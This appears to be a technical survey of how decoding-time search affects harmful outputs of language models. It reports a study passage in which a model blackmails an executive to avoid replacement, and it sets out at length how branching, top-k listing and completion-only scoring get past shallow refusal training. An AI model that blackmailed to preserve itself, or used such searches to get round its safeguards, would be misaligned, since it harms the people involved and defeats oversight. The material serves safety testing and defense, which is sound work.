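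When a request is harmless, the model has no reason to refuse it, so opening refusals don't limit how much branching can increase harm. Suppose that at one later step of a harmless task, the model produces a harmful option with probability 0.01, and the scoring function prefers that option. Sampling four candidates at that step raises the chance of selecting it to 3.9%, and sampling 64 raises it to 47%.

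### How far selection can raise a probability

When the proposer samples $k$ candidates for a step and the scoring function keeps the best, an option can be selected only if it is among those candidates. The chance of that is at most $k$ times the option's original probability, whatever that probability is.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability. If no two options have the same score, best-of-$k$ selects option $y$ with probability

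$$\pi^{(k)}(y)=F(y)^k-F^-(y)^k$$

where $F(y)$ is the chance that one sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the chance that it scores lower. The difference between them is $p$, the option's original probability. For the highest-scoring option, the formula becomes $1-(1-p)^k$, which is close to $kp$ when $p$ is small. For the lowest-scoring option, it becomes $p^k$. With four candidates, an option with a probability of 0.01 therefore rises to 3.9% if it scores highest and falls to one in a hundred million if it scores lowest. Whether branching promotes harm or suppresses it depends on what the scoring function rewards.

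The same work limits how far selection can move the whole distribution away from the proposer's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{(k)}\,\|\,\pi\big)\le\ln k-\frac{k-1}{k}$$

The expression comes from ranking each possible answer by the share of samples it beats. When there are many possible answers and each is improbable, a single sample's rank $v$ is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, while the rank of the best of $k$ has density close to $kv^{k-1}$. The divergence between those two distributions is $\ln k-(k-1)/k$. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which earlier papers often treated as the exact divergence for best-of-$k$, is an upper limit. With two equally likely answers, for example, the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as $k$ increases.

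When a search keeps the best of $k$ candidates at each step and continues from it, the total divergence is at most the expected number of steps multiplied by the limit for one step. With four candidates per step, that limit is 0.64 for one step and 3.18 for five. Best-of-64 on complete answers has almost the same limit, 3.17. But the five-step search can multiply the probability of a particular answer by as much as $4^5=1{,}024$, compared with 64 for best-of-64. It also generates only 20 steps, compared with 320 for best-of-64.

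Beirami and colleagues suggest that their results may help preserve safety by showing that a system stays close to a safe reference model. For rare harms, the KL limit gives little assurance, because a divergence of 3.17 is compatible with an event's probability rising from 0.1% to about 56%. The $k$-fold limit is far more useful, since it allows at most 6.4% for 64 samples.

A similar limit covers searches that keep several branches. Let $b_t$ be the most continuations that the search samples from any one prefix at step $t$. If it never discarded a branch, the expected number of harmful answers would be at most $b_1b_2\cdots b_T$ times the probability that a single answer is harmful. Discarding branches can only reduce that number, and the chance of finding at least one harmful answer cannot exceed it. The opening sets a second limit:

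$$P(\text{harm found})\le\min\big(b_1b_2\cdots b_T\,P(\text{harm}),\;\; b_1\,P(\text{first step avoids refusal})\big)$$

In the example with one later step, the two limits are 12.8% and 6.4%, so the opening is the tighter constraint. Later branching does not affect the second limit, but a tree search that keeps returning to the start raises it, because every new first step counts toward $b_1$. With 1,000 first steps, the chance that at least one avoids refusal is 63%.

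These limits apply when the search samples its candidates. Some searches instead list the most probable next tokens and try each in turn. If the only token that avoids refusal has a probability of 0.001 but ranks tenth, 64 samples include it 6.2% of the time, while a list of the top ten always includes it. A search can return only text that its proposer proposes, but it can make a rare sequence common, and listing candidates removes the $k$-fold limit on that increase.

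### Recognizing a harmful branch early

The worked example assumes that the scoring function can predict how a partial answer will turn out. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is a demanding assumption. The ideal score in a search for some event is the probability that the event will eventually happen, given the prefix. When the event is harm, and harm is scored as either 0 or 1, this probability equals Young's conditional expected harm.

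In the example, the ideal score is 0.0005 before the first step, 0.5 after a first step that avoids refusal, and 0 after a refusal. Calculating it exactly for a real model would require summing over every possible continuation. GPT-2 Small, which is tiny by current standards, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about $10^{47}$ possible sequences of ten tokens. Before the first token, the ideal score is also the probability that the researchers set out to estimate.

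A scoring function could learn from the model's own answers instead, but an event with a probability of 0.0005 appears only about once in 2,000 answers. Yang and colleagues point out that this leaves little data to learn from. A useful score must also distinguish partial answers that are closer to the event from those further away, even when none of them reach it.

Errors in scoring partial answers quickly cancel the advantage of branching. Suppose the search in the short example mistakenly discards half the first steps that avoid refusal. Its chance of finding a harmful answer then falls from 5.8% to 3.0%, slightly below that of best-of-64 with a perfect judge of finished answers. Shallow alignment probably makes the first judgment easier, because a stock refusal looks very different from an agreement to help. Later judgments may be harder, because the continuations all sound cooperative.

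### What searches found in practice

*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025; not the Lin of *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*) compared sampling with two kinds of search on 128 harmful requests. One was a beam search that kept the most probable partial answers, and the other was a tree search guided by a score for harm. All three methods had the same token budget for each request. The table gives the share of requests for which each method found a harmful answer.

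| Model | Plain sampling | Beam search by probability | Tree search guided by harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 (7B) | 91.4% | 84.4% | 95.3% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 3.9% | 3.1% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 11.7% | 14.1% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 10.9% | 9.4% | 13.3% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 32.0% | 32.8% | 34.4% |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 14.1% | 14.8% | 21.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 14.1% | 11.7% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 4.7% | 3.1% | 7.8% |

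The beam search is the most informative comparison because it branches throughout the answer without any preference for harm. It found fewer harmful answers than plain sampling on five of the eight models and only slightly more on the other three. Branching from partial answers was therefore not enough to produce more harmful answers. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) identifies a likely reason in its analysis of reasoning tasks: a search that ranks partial answers by probability may discard the prefixes that a final reward would favor. When refusals are the most probable openings, such a search tends to keep them.

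The guided search got harmful answers to more requests than sampling did on every model, but on five of the eight the difference was only three or four requests out of 128, or about 2 or 3 percentage points. The main exception was Llama 3.1 (8B), which gave harmful answers to 31 requests under guided search and 15 under sampling.

Even this difference is weak evidence about branching deep in an answer. The search explored unlikely openings more than ordinary sampling would, so part of its advantage may come from getting past refusal. On Llama 3.1 (8B), within the time limit, it reached about 23 tokens into an answer, about the length of that model's average refusal. It also ran out of time on 69.5% of requests to that model, so a longer search might find more.

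Lin and colleagues also varied how improbable a harmful answer could be and still count. For Llama 3.1 (8B), the search found harmful answers to 12.5% of requests when the answers had to be at least as probable as a typical answer of the same length. The rate rose to 24.2% when they could be up to ten thousand times less probable, and to 31.3% when they could be up to a hundred million times less probable. Many of the harmful answers this search found are therefore ones a user would rarely see from ordinary sampling.

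A model whose safety training extends beyond the opening of an answer can withstand this kind of search. In the same study, one model had latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave safely despite disturbances to its internal state. Its rate of harmful answers under search was 0% with the default sampling rule and 2.3% with a looser one.

A guided search can find even rarer answers. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) add up the probabilities of the harmful answers their search finds for a request. The sum is a guaranteed minimum for the model's total probability of answering that request harmfully. The largest minimum was about $3\times10^{-14}$ on Phi-4 and about $10^{-6}$ on Llama-3.2-3B. Plain sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful answers.

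That budget allowed only about a dozen samples from Phi-4, too few to rule out even a 26% chance of harm, so the comparison is weak evidence about sampling with more computation. In three of the four experiments, an answer could also count as harmful just for containing a word from a short list. Still, one finding closely matches the idea of shallow alignment. The search found a token after which the model answered harmfully. The model rarely produced this token but always ranked it among its ten most probable options, so a search that lists those options would reach it every time.

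### Continuing an answer or opening a new turn

In all these calculations, each branch continues the same answer. Many programs instead open a new turn at each node of the tree. In the Game of 24, for example, a program could send a new request that lists the remaining numbers and asks for the next equation. Both methods can explore the same tree, but with new turns every candidate begins at the start of a response, where safety training has the strongest effect.

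*Any-Depth Alignment* found that the tokens that open a turn carry a strong signal for refusal even after a long harmful passage, so opening a new turn during a search may give the model another chance to refuse. This is an inference, because the experiment inserted the tokens into harmful answers imposed on the model and did not compare searches. A direct test would run the same search with and without new turns and measure refusals at every node.

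Branching from a partial answer could make harmful output much more likely. In the short example, the search finds harmful output 5.8% of the time when later steps continue the same answer. If each later candidate has to open a new turn and gets past refusal only one time in ten, the rate falls to 1.2%. If it gets past refusal only one time in a thousand, the same rate as at the start, the search finds harmful output about 0.01% of the time.

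These figures treat each refusal as independent of earlier ones, which probably makes new turns look safer than they are. A request that already contains a cooperative first step may make the model more likely to cooperate again. The program might also send only a fragment of the task, such as an innocent-looking calculation, without the original request. The model would then have less reason to refuse, so opening a new turn could even make harm more likely.

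The closest evidence on repeated steps is mixed. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning to search the web with versions that had only instruction tuning, testing both under attack. The Qwen search model's queries were less safe than those of the instruction-tuned version at all ten positions in a sequence. The Llama search model's first few queries were less safe, but later ones became safer, and this happened faster when the queries followed a refusal. These were successive queries within a task, not separate turns, but the results suggest that whether a model becomes safer again after an unsafe step depends on the model and on what is already in its context.

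## How the scoring function decides which branches survive

Branching generates candidate continuations, and the search favors harmful ones only if its scoring function gives them higher scores. Few developers would reward harm on purpose, but many reward completing the task, which can unintentionally score compliance with a harmful request above a refusal.

### How a tree search divides its visits

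Many tree searches choose where to go next with a rule from AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that reached superhuman strength at board games. At each branching point, the search takes the option $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a)+c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the option's estimated value, based on the scores from earlier visits, and $N(a)$ is the number of those visits. The prior $P(a)$ is the probability the proposer gives the option. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is proportional to the prior and shrinks each time the search visits the option. The constant $c$ sets how much the bonus counts. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) applied the rule outside games, to search for mathematical proofs, with a model's probabilities for each proof step as the priors.

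Suppose an aligned model assigns 99% probability to refusing and 1% to complying, both options have the same value, and $c$ is 1. After $n$ visits to the refusal, its bonus is $0.99\sqrt{n}/(1+n)$, while the bonus for complying is $0.01\sqrt{n}$. Complying has the larger bonus once $1+n$ exceeds 99, so the search first visits it after about 99 visits to the refusal.

When the options have equal values, $c$ and $\sqrt{n}$ cancel out, and only the ratio of the priors matters. The search would make about 999 visits before trying an option with a prior of 0.1%. If the values stay equal over a long search, each option's share of the visits approaches its prior, so the search reproduces the proposer's probabilities, including any effect safety training had on them.

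This calculation assumes that the search lists both options. If it samples four candidates at a time instead, the 1% option appears in only 3.9% of batches.

### When refusing scores zero

Suppose the score measures only task completion, so a refusal earns 0 and a harmful answer that completes the task earns 1. The table compares this score with three others, using the same priors. It assumes that one visit reveals an option's true value and that unvisited options start with a value of zero, as in the description of AlphaZero in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026).

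| Option with a 99% prior | Option with a 1% prior | Visits before the 1% option's first | Its share of 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, scores 0 | Harmful answer, scores 0 | 99 | 1% |
| Refusal, scores 0 | Harmful answer, scores 1 | 99 | 90% |
| Refusal, scores 1 | Harmful answer, scores 0 | About 10,200 | 0% |
| Safe way to do the task, scores 0.9 | Harmful way, scores 1 | About 8,300 | 0% |

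In the second row, a single visit to the harmful answer raises its value to 1, and the search returns to it about 10,000 times before the refusal's bonus is large enough for the search to visit the refusal again. AlphaZero's final choice follows the visit counts, so the search chooses the harmful answer 90% of the time, while the model would choose it 1% of the time.

The last row shows that scoring a refusal at zero makes the harmful answer look better by comparison. It also leaves the search without a good option, so the search keeps exploring. When a safe way of doing the task scores 0.9, the search gains little by trying anything else, even though the harmful way scores slightly higher.

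The starting value of unvisited options also matters. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) sets it to −1, the same as a loss. In the second row, that choice would delay the first visit to the harmful answer from 99 visits to about 10,200.

A longer search also relies less on the proposer. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) shows that AlphaZero's visit shares approximately maximize expected value minus a KL penalty for departing from the priors. RLHF has a similar objective, but it measures the divergence in the other direction and normally keeps the penalty's weight fixed. In the search, the weight falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the total number of visits. With two options and an exploration constant of $c=1$, the weight is about 0.098 after 100 visits and 0.010 after 10,000. Safety training that acts only through the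 priors therefore loses influence as the search continues, unless the scores also favor safety.

A developer can build a preference for safe answers into the score. *ARMOR* (2025) multiplies an answer's helpfulness by its safety score, which is −1 for an unsafe reply to a harmful request, so the more helpful such a reply is, the lower it scores.

### Does any harmful answer exceed a stated likelihood?

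Safety testers can reward harm deliberately, to find answers that ordinary sampling would miss. Lin and colleagues phrase such a test as a yes-or-no question. Take a model $M$, a request $p$, a sampling rule $D$ and a judge $J$ that returns 1 for a harmful answer. Is there an answer $r$ such that

$$\Pr_D[r\mid M,p]\ \ge\ \tau(|r|)\quad\text{and}\quad J(p,r)=1\,?$$

The threshold $\tau$ depends on the answer's length $|r|$, because even an ordinary answer becomes less probable as it gets longer. For an answer of $n$ tokens, the threshold is $\tau(n)=\varepsilon L_n$, where $L_n$ is the expected probability of the first $n$ tokens of an answer that the model samples. The researchers estimated $L_n$ on harmless requests. In the main tests $\varepsilon$ was $10^{-4}$, so a harmful answer counted if its probability was at least one ten-thousandth of $L_n$.

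Lin and colleagues say this setting covers harmful answers that might appear once in 10,000 generations, but the threshold can be far lower. If $L_{50}$ corresponds to a probability of 0.8 per token, then $L_{50}$ is about $1.4\times10^{-5}$ and the threshold is $1.4\times10^{-9}$, or about one generation in 700 million.

The question also concerns one exact answer at a time. Suppose a model answers harmfully 1% of the time, spread evenly over ten million different 50-token wordings. Each wording has a probability of $10^{-9}$, so none reaches the threshold and the correct reply is "no". The reply can therefore be "no" when users would often see harmful answers, or "yes" because of a single answer they would almost never see. The total probability of harm is closer to the risk a user faces, and Nazeri and colleagues calculate a guaranteed minimum for it.

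With a limit of ten minutes per request, the guided tree search from the earlier comparison found qualifying answers for as few as 7.0% of requests on Llama 2 and as many as 95.3% on Vicuna 1.5, the lowest and highest shares among the eight models.

When the search finds a harmful answer, it returns that answer, so others can check it. A negative result is much harder to establish because there are so many possible answers. The search may rule out every branch above the threshold, or it may run out of time first. The published percentages imply the following counts for two of the models.

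| Outcome, out of 128 requests | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Llama 3.1 (70B) |
|---|---|---|
| Found a harmful answer | 31 | 17 |
| Ruled out every branch | 8 | 58 |
| Ran out of time | 89 | 53 |

For the smaller model, the search reached a definite "no" on only eight requests, so its rate of 24.2% is a minimum. The larger model looks safer because the search found fewer harmful answers and finished more often.

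Even a completed search covers only one sampling rule. Under some other rules, the search found harmful answers from Llama 3.1 (8B) to more than 90% of requests. For 30 of the 128 requests, it found no harmful answer under the default rule but quickly found one after a slight change to the rule. Lin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have fitted the default settings too closely. They call their method a tool for falsification because it can disprove a claim of safety but not prove one. It also covers only single requests, not conversations in which the harmful intent emerges gradually.

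The search can also correct results from simpler tests that make a model look too safe. Many evaluations of attacks check only the answer built from the most probable token at each position. When an attack had already altered the requests, this method found harmful answers to 25.0% of the requests on Llama 3.1 and 13.3% on Qwen 3, while the search found them for 39.1% and 46.9%.

### Removing unsafe branches

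A search can also use its scores to make answers safer. The simplest design needs no separate scoring model. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on text with a special tag inserted only in unsafe passages, at random positions amounting to 5% of each passage. The model learned to expect the tag in unsafe text, so the probability it gives the tag can serve as a warning.

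Their safe beam search uses that warning at every token:

1. It extends each partial answer with several likely next tokens.
2. For each candidate, it computes the probability that the following token would be the tag.
3. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the rest, it keeps the most probable candidates, as an ordinary beam search would.

The cut is relative, so the search discards four of eight candidates however many are heading toward harm. If six are, at least two of them survive, and the last step may select those because they are more probable. If all eight are harmless, discarding four may reduce quality somewhat.

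The full method reduced attack success from 38.8% to 8.4%, measured after harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics. Most of that reduction came from changes to the pretraining data, such as rewriting harmful text as educational material, which alone lowered the rate to 20.0%. The tags and the search together account for the remaining 11.6 percentage points. The tags had to be part of pretraining to have this effect. When the researchers introduced them only during instruction tuning, the rate after the same fine-tuning was about 30%.

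Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested search more directly in *SAFFRON-1* by applying it after the start of a harmful answer, where shallow alignment offers the least protection. They gave Llama 3 8B ten tokens of a harmful answer and let each method write at most 32 more. All the search methods had about the same computing budget, enough for best-of-N to sample 32 answers. The table gives attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests.

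| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Every method made the model safer without changing its parameters, so safe continuations were often possible even after a harmful start. But the two ordinary searches did worse than best-of-N, which branches only at the point where the harmful text ends. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the amount of computation scoring takes. Best-of-N calls the reward model once for each finished answer, while a tree search calls it for every candidate at every step. Doubling the number of candidates per step in a beam search lowered attack success from 78.1% to 56.2%, but took 2.6 times as much computation.

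Saffron-1 reduces computation with a reward model that scores every possible next token in a single call. This reward model is a version of Llama Guard 3 1B, a small safety classifier from Meta, adapted using four million scored prefixes. The search keeps the partial answers with the highest predicted safety, using only tokens to which the language model assigns a high probability. Saffron-1 reduced attack success to about 40% with roughly a third of the computation that best-of-N needed.

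Attack success on HEx-PHI fell as the search kept more partial answers, from 82.7% with one to 66.7% with four, 49.7% with 16 and 33.6% with 64, the largest number tested. Some attacks may still have succeeded because harmful starts differ in how often a safe continuation follows. If every request had the same 10.3% chance of a safe continuation, 32 samples would all be harmful only 3% of the time, and best-of-N with a perfect judge would fail no more often. In the experiment, best-of-N failed 58.2% of the time. Either some requests almost never had a safe continuation, or the reward model often failed to choose one.

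### Predicting harm before it appears

Saffron-1 scores the text written so far, but a branch that looks safe can later become harmful. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) tests whether a score can predict this. SingProbe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal state at each token to estimate how unsafe the answer is. It adds less than 0.5% to the time per token, so scoring many branches adds little time.

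In the first test, the researchers took 500 requests, each with the beginning of an answer that contained nothing harmful so far. They recorded SingProbe's score at the last token, had the model write eight continuations of each beginning, and used a separate classifier to judge whether they were unsafe. About 2% of continuations were unsafe in the group with the lowest scores, compared with 43% in the group with the highest. The share of unsafe continuations estimates Young's conditional expected harm, the quantity an ideal search would use, so the score carries some information about it.

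The second test simulated the removal of branches. Ant Group chose 16 safe beginnings for which three to five of the eight continuations were unsafe. The model extended each beginning with 24 different 64-token passages, making 384 branches, and then wrote eight continuations of each branch. The table shows the share of unsafe continuations among the branches that remained.

| Branches removed | At random | By SingProbe's score | By observed share of unsafe continuations |
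|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 50% | About 76% | 53% | 53% |
| 90% | About 76% | 22% | Near 0% |

When half the branches are removed, SingProbe does as well as a method that is given every branch's outcome in advance. These figures imply that about 99% of the continuations from the removed half were unsafe. As the last row shows, SingProbe is less good at finding the safest branches, and a search that keeps only one or two branches depends on that ability.

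The simulation removed branches from a finished collection, so it did not test a search that prunes as it writes. If the ranking covered all 16 beginnings together, some of the improvement may have come from dropping the most dangerous requests entirely, whereas a real search has to find a safe branch for each request.

The starting rate of 76% is surprising because the researchers had chosen beginnings with unsafe rates of 38% to 63%. Requiring 24 different passages may have brought in less probable text that was more likely to lead to harm. If so, diverse branching can raise the risk before any selection, but the researchers did not design the test to measure this.

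### How reliable is a score for an unfinished answer?

*Alphazero-like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (2023) calls building a reliable value function and reward model "the main issue" for tree search on language models. If a search follows a bad score during testing, the tester wastes time but a judge can still check the final answer, whereas a safety system that makes the same error may show the user a harmful answer.

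Scoring a partial answer is difficult partly because the correct score is hard to determine. Harm often depends on how several sentences combine, so a single word or token may have no clear label. Ant Group inspected an existing dataset with a label for every token and found many errors. For its own benchmark, it had a model label the partial answer after each sentence and recorded where the answer first became unsafe.

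Most unsafe answers in existing datasets also turn harmful near the beginning, so a classifier can score well on them by reacting to the request without following the answer. Ant Group's benchmark therefore includes harmful answers with long safe beginnings, as well as harmless answers to harmful requests. Performance can be measured by how often a classifier rates a random unsafe token higher than a random safe one. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard did so 95.4% of the time on the older dataset, but only 89.0% and 85.3% of the time on the two versions of the new benchmark. SingProbe scored 95.5% on the older dataset and 96.0% and 92.9% on the new benchmark, though SingProbe's developers also designed that benchmark.

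SingProbe performed worse when the model wrote its own answers. It matched the majority label of three other classifiers 96.4% of the time, but high agreement was easy to reach because most of the answers were safe. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe answers it caught with the share of its warnings that were correct, was 0.65. The other classifiers scored between 0.52 and 0.60 in the same test, so even good classifiers often disagree about which answers are unsafe.

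The choice of judge can change a result substantially. When Lin and colleagues changed only the judge in a separate comparison on Llama 2, the share of requests with a harmful answer ranged from 52.6% to 70.0% across several language-model judges, and was 35.0% with a simple word filter. This variation may arise partly because some judges guide the search better, and partly because some classify more answers as harmful. Lin and colleagues also found answers that open with a refusal and then provide what the user asked for, so an apology at the start does not determine how an answer ends.

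Selection makes scoring errors more important, because a search favors the highest-scoring candidates, and a high score may be a mistake. Suppose 60 of 64 candidates are harmful, and the scoring function wrongly gives 2% of harmful candidates its top safety score. Then the chance that at least one harmful candidate has the top score is 70%. A wider search also finds more candidates that really are safe, and in the Saffron-1 experiment this benefit outweighed the added errors, since attack success kept falling up to a width of 64. But those answers were at most 32 tokens long, so a safe-looking branch had few tokens in which to turn harmful.

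Saffron-1's reward model scores every token in the vocabulary, including tokens that never appeared in its training data, such as many from languages other than English. Qiu and colleagues prove that training never corrects part of the score for these tokens, so these tokens could score high for no good reason. They therefore prevent the search from choosing these tokens.

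## Branching inside a model's reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, often for hundreds of tokens, and a search can branch anywhere in that text. The model's output therefore starts with reasoning, and a refusal may come much later. Yang, Yu and colleagues (*First Token Matters*, 2026) sampled many responses to harmful requests from two small models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model. The vast majority began with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", including responses that ended in a refusal.

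The model's internal state at the start of its reasoning can be used to predict whether it will refuse, although its opening words no longer can. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal state at the first reasoning token of four open models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B). Given one response that would end in refusal and one that would not, the classifier ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. A classifier given only the token itself did little better than chance.

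This doesn't mean the model has already decided. Its internal state also reflects what it has understood about the request, and an obviously harmful request will probably end in refusal whether or not the reasoning contributes anything.

Young's conditional expected harm therefore defines "early" in a reasoning model better than a token count does. A position is early if the text written there can still change how the answer is likely to turn out. The three-hundredth token of a long deliberation may be early, and the tenth may be late if the model is only going to justify a settled outcome. In *ShallowDefend*, for example, training had its largest effect near the decision token, after a whole assessment.

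### Unsafe reasoning and unsafe answers

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAFECHAIN*, judged the reasoning and the final answer separately. They gave harmful requests to models in the DeepSeek R1 family, from one with 1.5 billion parameters to the full R1, and used the classifier Llama Guard to label each part of the responses. The table gives the share of responses to StrongReject requests in each category.

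| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe reasoning | 41.1% | 1.7% |
| Unsafe reasoning | 22.4% | 34.8% |

On StrongReject, the answer was unsafe 61% of the time after unsafe reasoning (34.8 out of 57.2) and 4% of the time after safe reasoning (1.7 out of 42.8). On WildJailbreak, whose requests disguise their intent, the figures were 82% and 12%. The models sometimes returned to safe behavior without intervention, since 39% of the unsafe reasoning on StrongReject still ended in a safe answer.

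Such a gap could arise even if the reasoning had no influence on the answer. Suppose half the requests are easy to refuse, and on those the reasoning is unsafe 10% of the time and the answer 2% of the time. On the other half, the figures are 90% and 65%. If reasoning and answer are independent for any given request, the answer is still unsafe 59% of the time after unsafe reasoning and 8% of the time after safe reasoning. Pooling the models can also produce such a gap, because the share of safe responses to StrongReject ranged from 19.2% for the smallest model to 84.7% for the full R1.

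*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a sentence in a model's reasoning can predict the answer while barely influencing it. When Qwen3-8B assessed job applicants, a sentence concluding that the answer was no preceded a rejection 99% of the time. The sentence had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier reasoning had already led to that conclusion.

Newer models show a similar association. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, gave 1,000 harmful WildJailbreak requests to Olmo 3 7B, GPT-OSS-20B and two small Qwen3 models. Most of the reasoning stayed safe, but when it became harmful, the answer tended to as well. These results help show how often models write unsafe reasoning unaided, though they have the same limitation as the earlier table.

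### Removing the reasoning

Jiang and colleagues also tested how the amount of reasoning affects safety. The 7-billion-parameter R1 model responded safely to 36.4% of StrongReject requests with its usual reasoning, 94.2% with one short imposed thought and 99.7% with no reasoning. Forcing it to reason for longer than usual raised the rate from 36.4% to only 42.2%.

This is causal evidence that the model's usual reasoning contributed to its unsafe responses, but it doesn't identify which part of the reasoning was responsible. Without reasoning, the model also begins its answer immediately, and ordinary refusal training has the most influence at the start of an answer. The result therefore resembles the rethinking safeguard in *Any-Depth Alignment*, which helped models refuse by giving them a new start to their answer.

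The effect was smaller on the newer models that Ri and colleagues tested. They sampled 32 responses to each request with reasoning and 32 without, and recorded whether most responses in each set were refusals. The two sets had the same majority outcome for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful. Reasoning made three of the models more likely to comply with both harmful and harmless requests, while it made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse both.

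The majority outcome can stay the same despite changes that matter to a search. If reasoning raised the chance of a harmful answer from 0.1% to 10%, the model would still refuse most of the time, but the chance of finding a harmful answer in 64 independent attempts would rise from 6% to near certainty.

### Sampling again from partial reasoning

To find out how soon the outcome settles, Ri and colleagues sampled eight reasoning traces for each request and cut each trace at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. They then sampled eight final responses from each shortened trace. If a share $q$ of those responses are refusals, the disagreement among them is

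$$4q(1-q)$$

which is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was already below 0.2 at the 20% mark for all four models, and it fell further as the traces grew longer. Ri and colleagues conclude that later reasoning mostly completes a course set near the start.

That is a fair reading for ordinary use, but a disagreement of 0.2 leaves considerable room for a search to find exceptions. Allowing for the small sample of eight, it could mean that about 6% of responses from every shortened trace go against the majority. Four new samples from such a trace would include at least one exception 22% of the time, and 64 samples would include one 98% of the time. The same average could also mean that 23% of traces are evenly split and the rest completely settled. Branching would then change many outcomes for the split traces and none for the others. The average alone doesn't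 show which is the case, and it combines harmful and harmless requests.

A second test looked at reversals, where the reasoning appears to switch between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance. Ri and colleagues took 500 requests, with four traces for each, and used three other models to label every sentence as leaning toward refusal, compliance or neither. At each reversal, they sampled 100 final responses from the reasoning before it and 100 from the reasoning after it. About 74% of reversals happened when at least 95% of responses already had the same outcome. Most reversals therefore looked like deliberation but didn't affect the answer much.

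A model's reasoning does not always settle on an answer so early. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint toward a wrong answer. They then gave the same model longer and longer portions of that reasoning, without the hint. Across 40 multiple-choice questions, the chance that the model gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The outcome of a harmful request may settle sooner because the request itself contains strong evidence of harm.

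### Sentences the model would have written

In Macar and colleagues' main experiments, a model at a fictional company can blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The model receives no harmful request, so the results do not measure refusal directly. However, the experiments do compare inserted text with text that the model sampled and another process selected, much as in a step-level search.

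The researchers tried to discourage blackmail by adding a sentence that, for example, expressed doubt or raised an ethical concern. They wrote some of these sentences by hand and took others from another model or from a different trace by the same model. In the alternative method, the model generated a batch of possible next sentences and the researchers kept those with the intended meaning. They repeated the comparison in a scenario about whistleblowing.

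Inserted sentences had average effects near zero. Selected sentences had much larger effects, and those with certain meanings eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing. In the blackmail scenario, 11.4% of selected sentences had no visible effect on the next stretch of reasoning, compared with 24.5% to 27.6% of inserted ones. Models often ignored inserted text or soon wrote something that overrode it.

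Experiments with imposed reasoning may therefore underestimate how strongly a search can steer a model. But selection might also favor moments when the model was already close to changing course, since the model has to generate the desired sentence itself. These sentences discouraged harm, and a search for harmful branches might work better or worse.

A model can return to an idea after someone deletes the sentence that expressed it, so Macar and colleagues resampled until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after roughly one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the rate of blackmail. Removing sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect. A search that discards an unsafe step may therefore need to keep checking for the same idea later.

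### Where refusal weakens

In some models, refusal seems to weaken just before the answer. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a linear probe to predict refusal from a model's internal state and applied it at every position in the reasoning. On harmful requests, the probe's refusal score for weakly aligned models rose, stayed high for most of the reasoning and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, which form a nearly fixed end-of-reasoning marker. Models that were safer overall, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

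Yang, Yu and colleagues studied three of the same DeepSeek models but found the loss at the start of generation instead. They compared each model with a related instruction-tuned model that answers without a reasoning trace. The two had fairly similar refusal signals while reading a harmful request, but at the first generated token the signal fell sharply in the reasoning model and stayed strong in the instruction-tuned one.

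The two studies measure different things, and neither directly measures an intention to refuse. Yin and colleagues trained their probe with harmful requests as examples of refusal and ordinary conversations as examples of non-refusal, so it may partly detect a harmful subject. A high score in the middle of the reasoning could then mean that the model recognizes harm without intending to refuse. In the other study, the instruction-tuned model is about to write a refusal at its first token, while the reasoning model is about to write "Okay", so some of the difference may come from that choice of words. A larger drop also did not mean a less safe model. The drop was 189% on the researchers' normalized scale for the 8-billion-parameter model and 20% for the 7-billion-parameter one, which was the less safe of the two.

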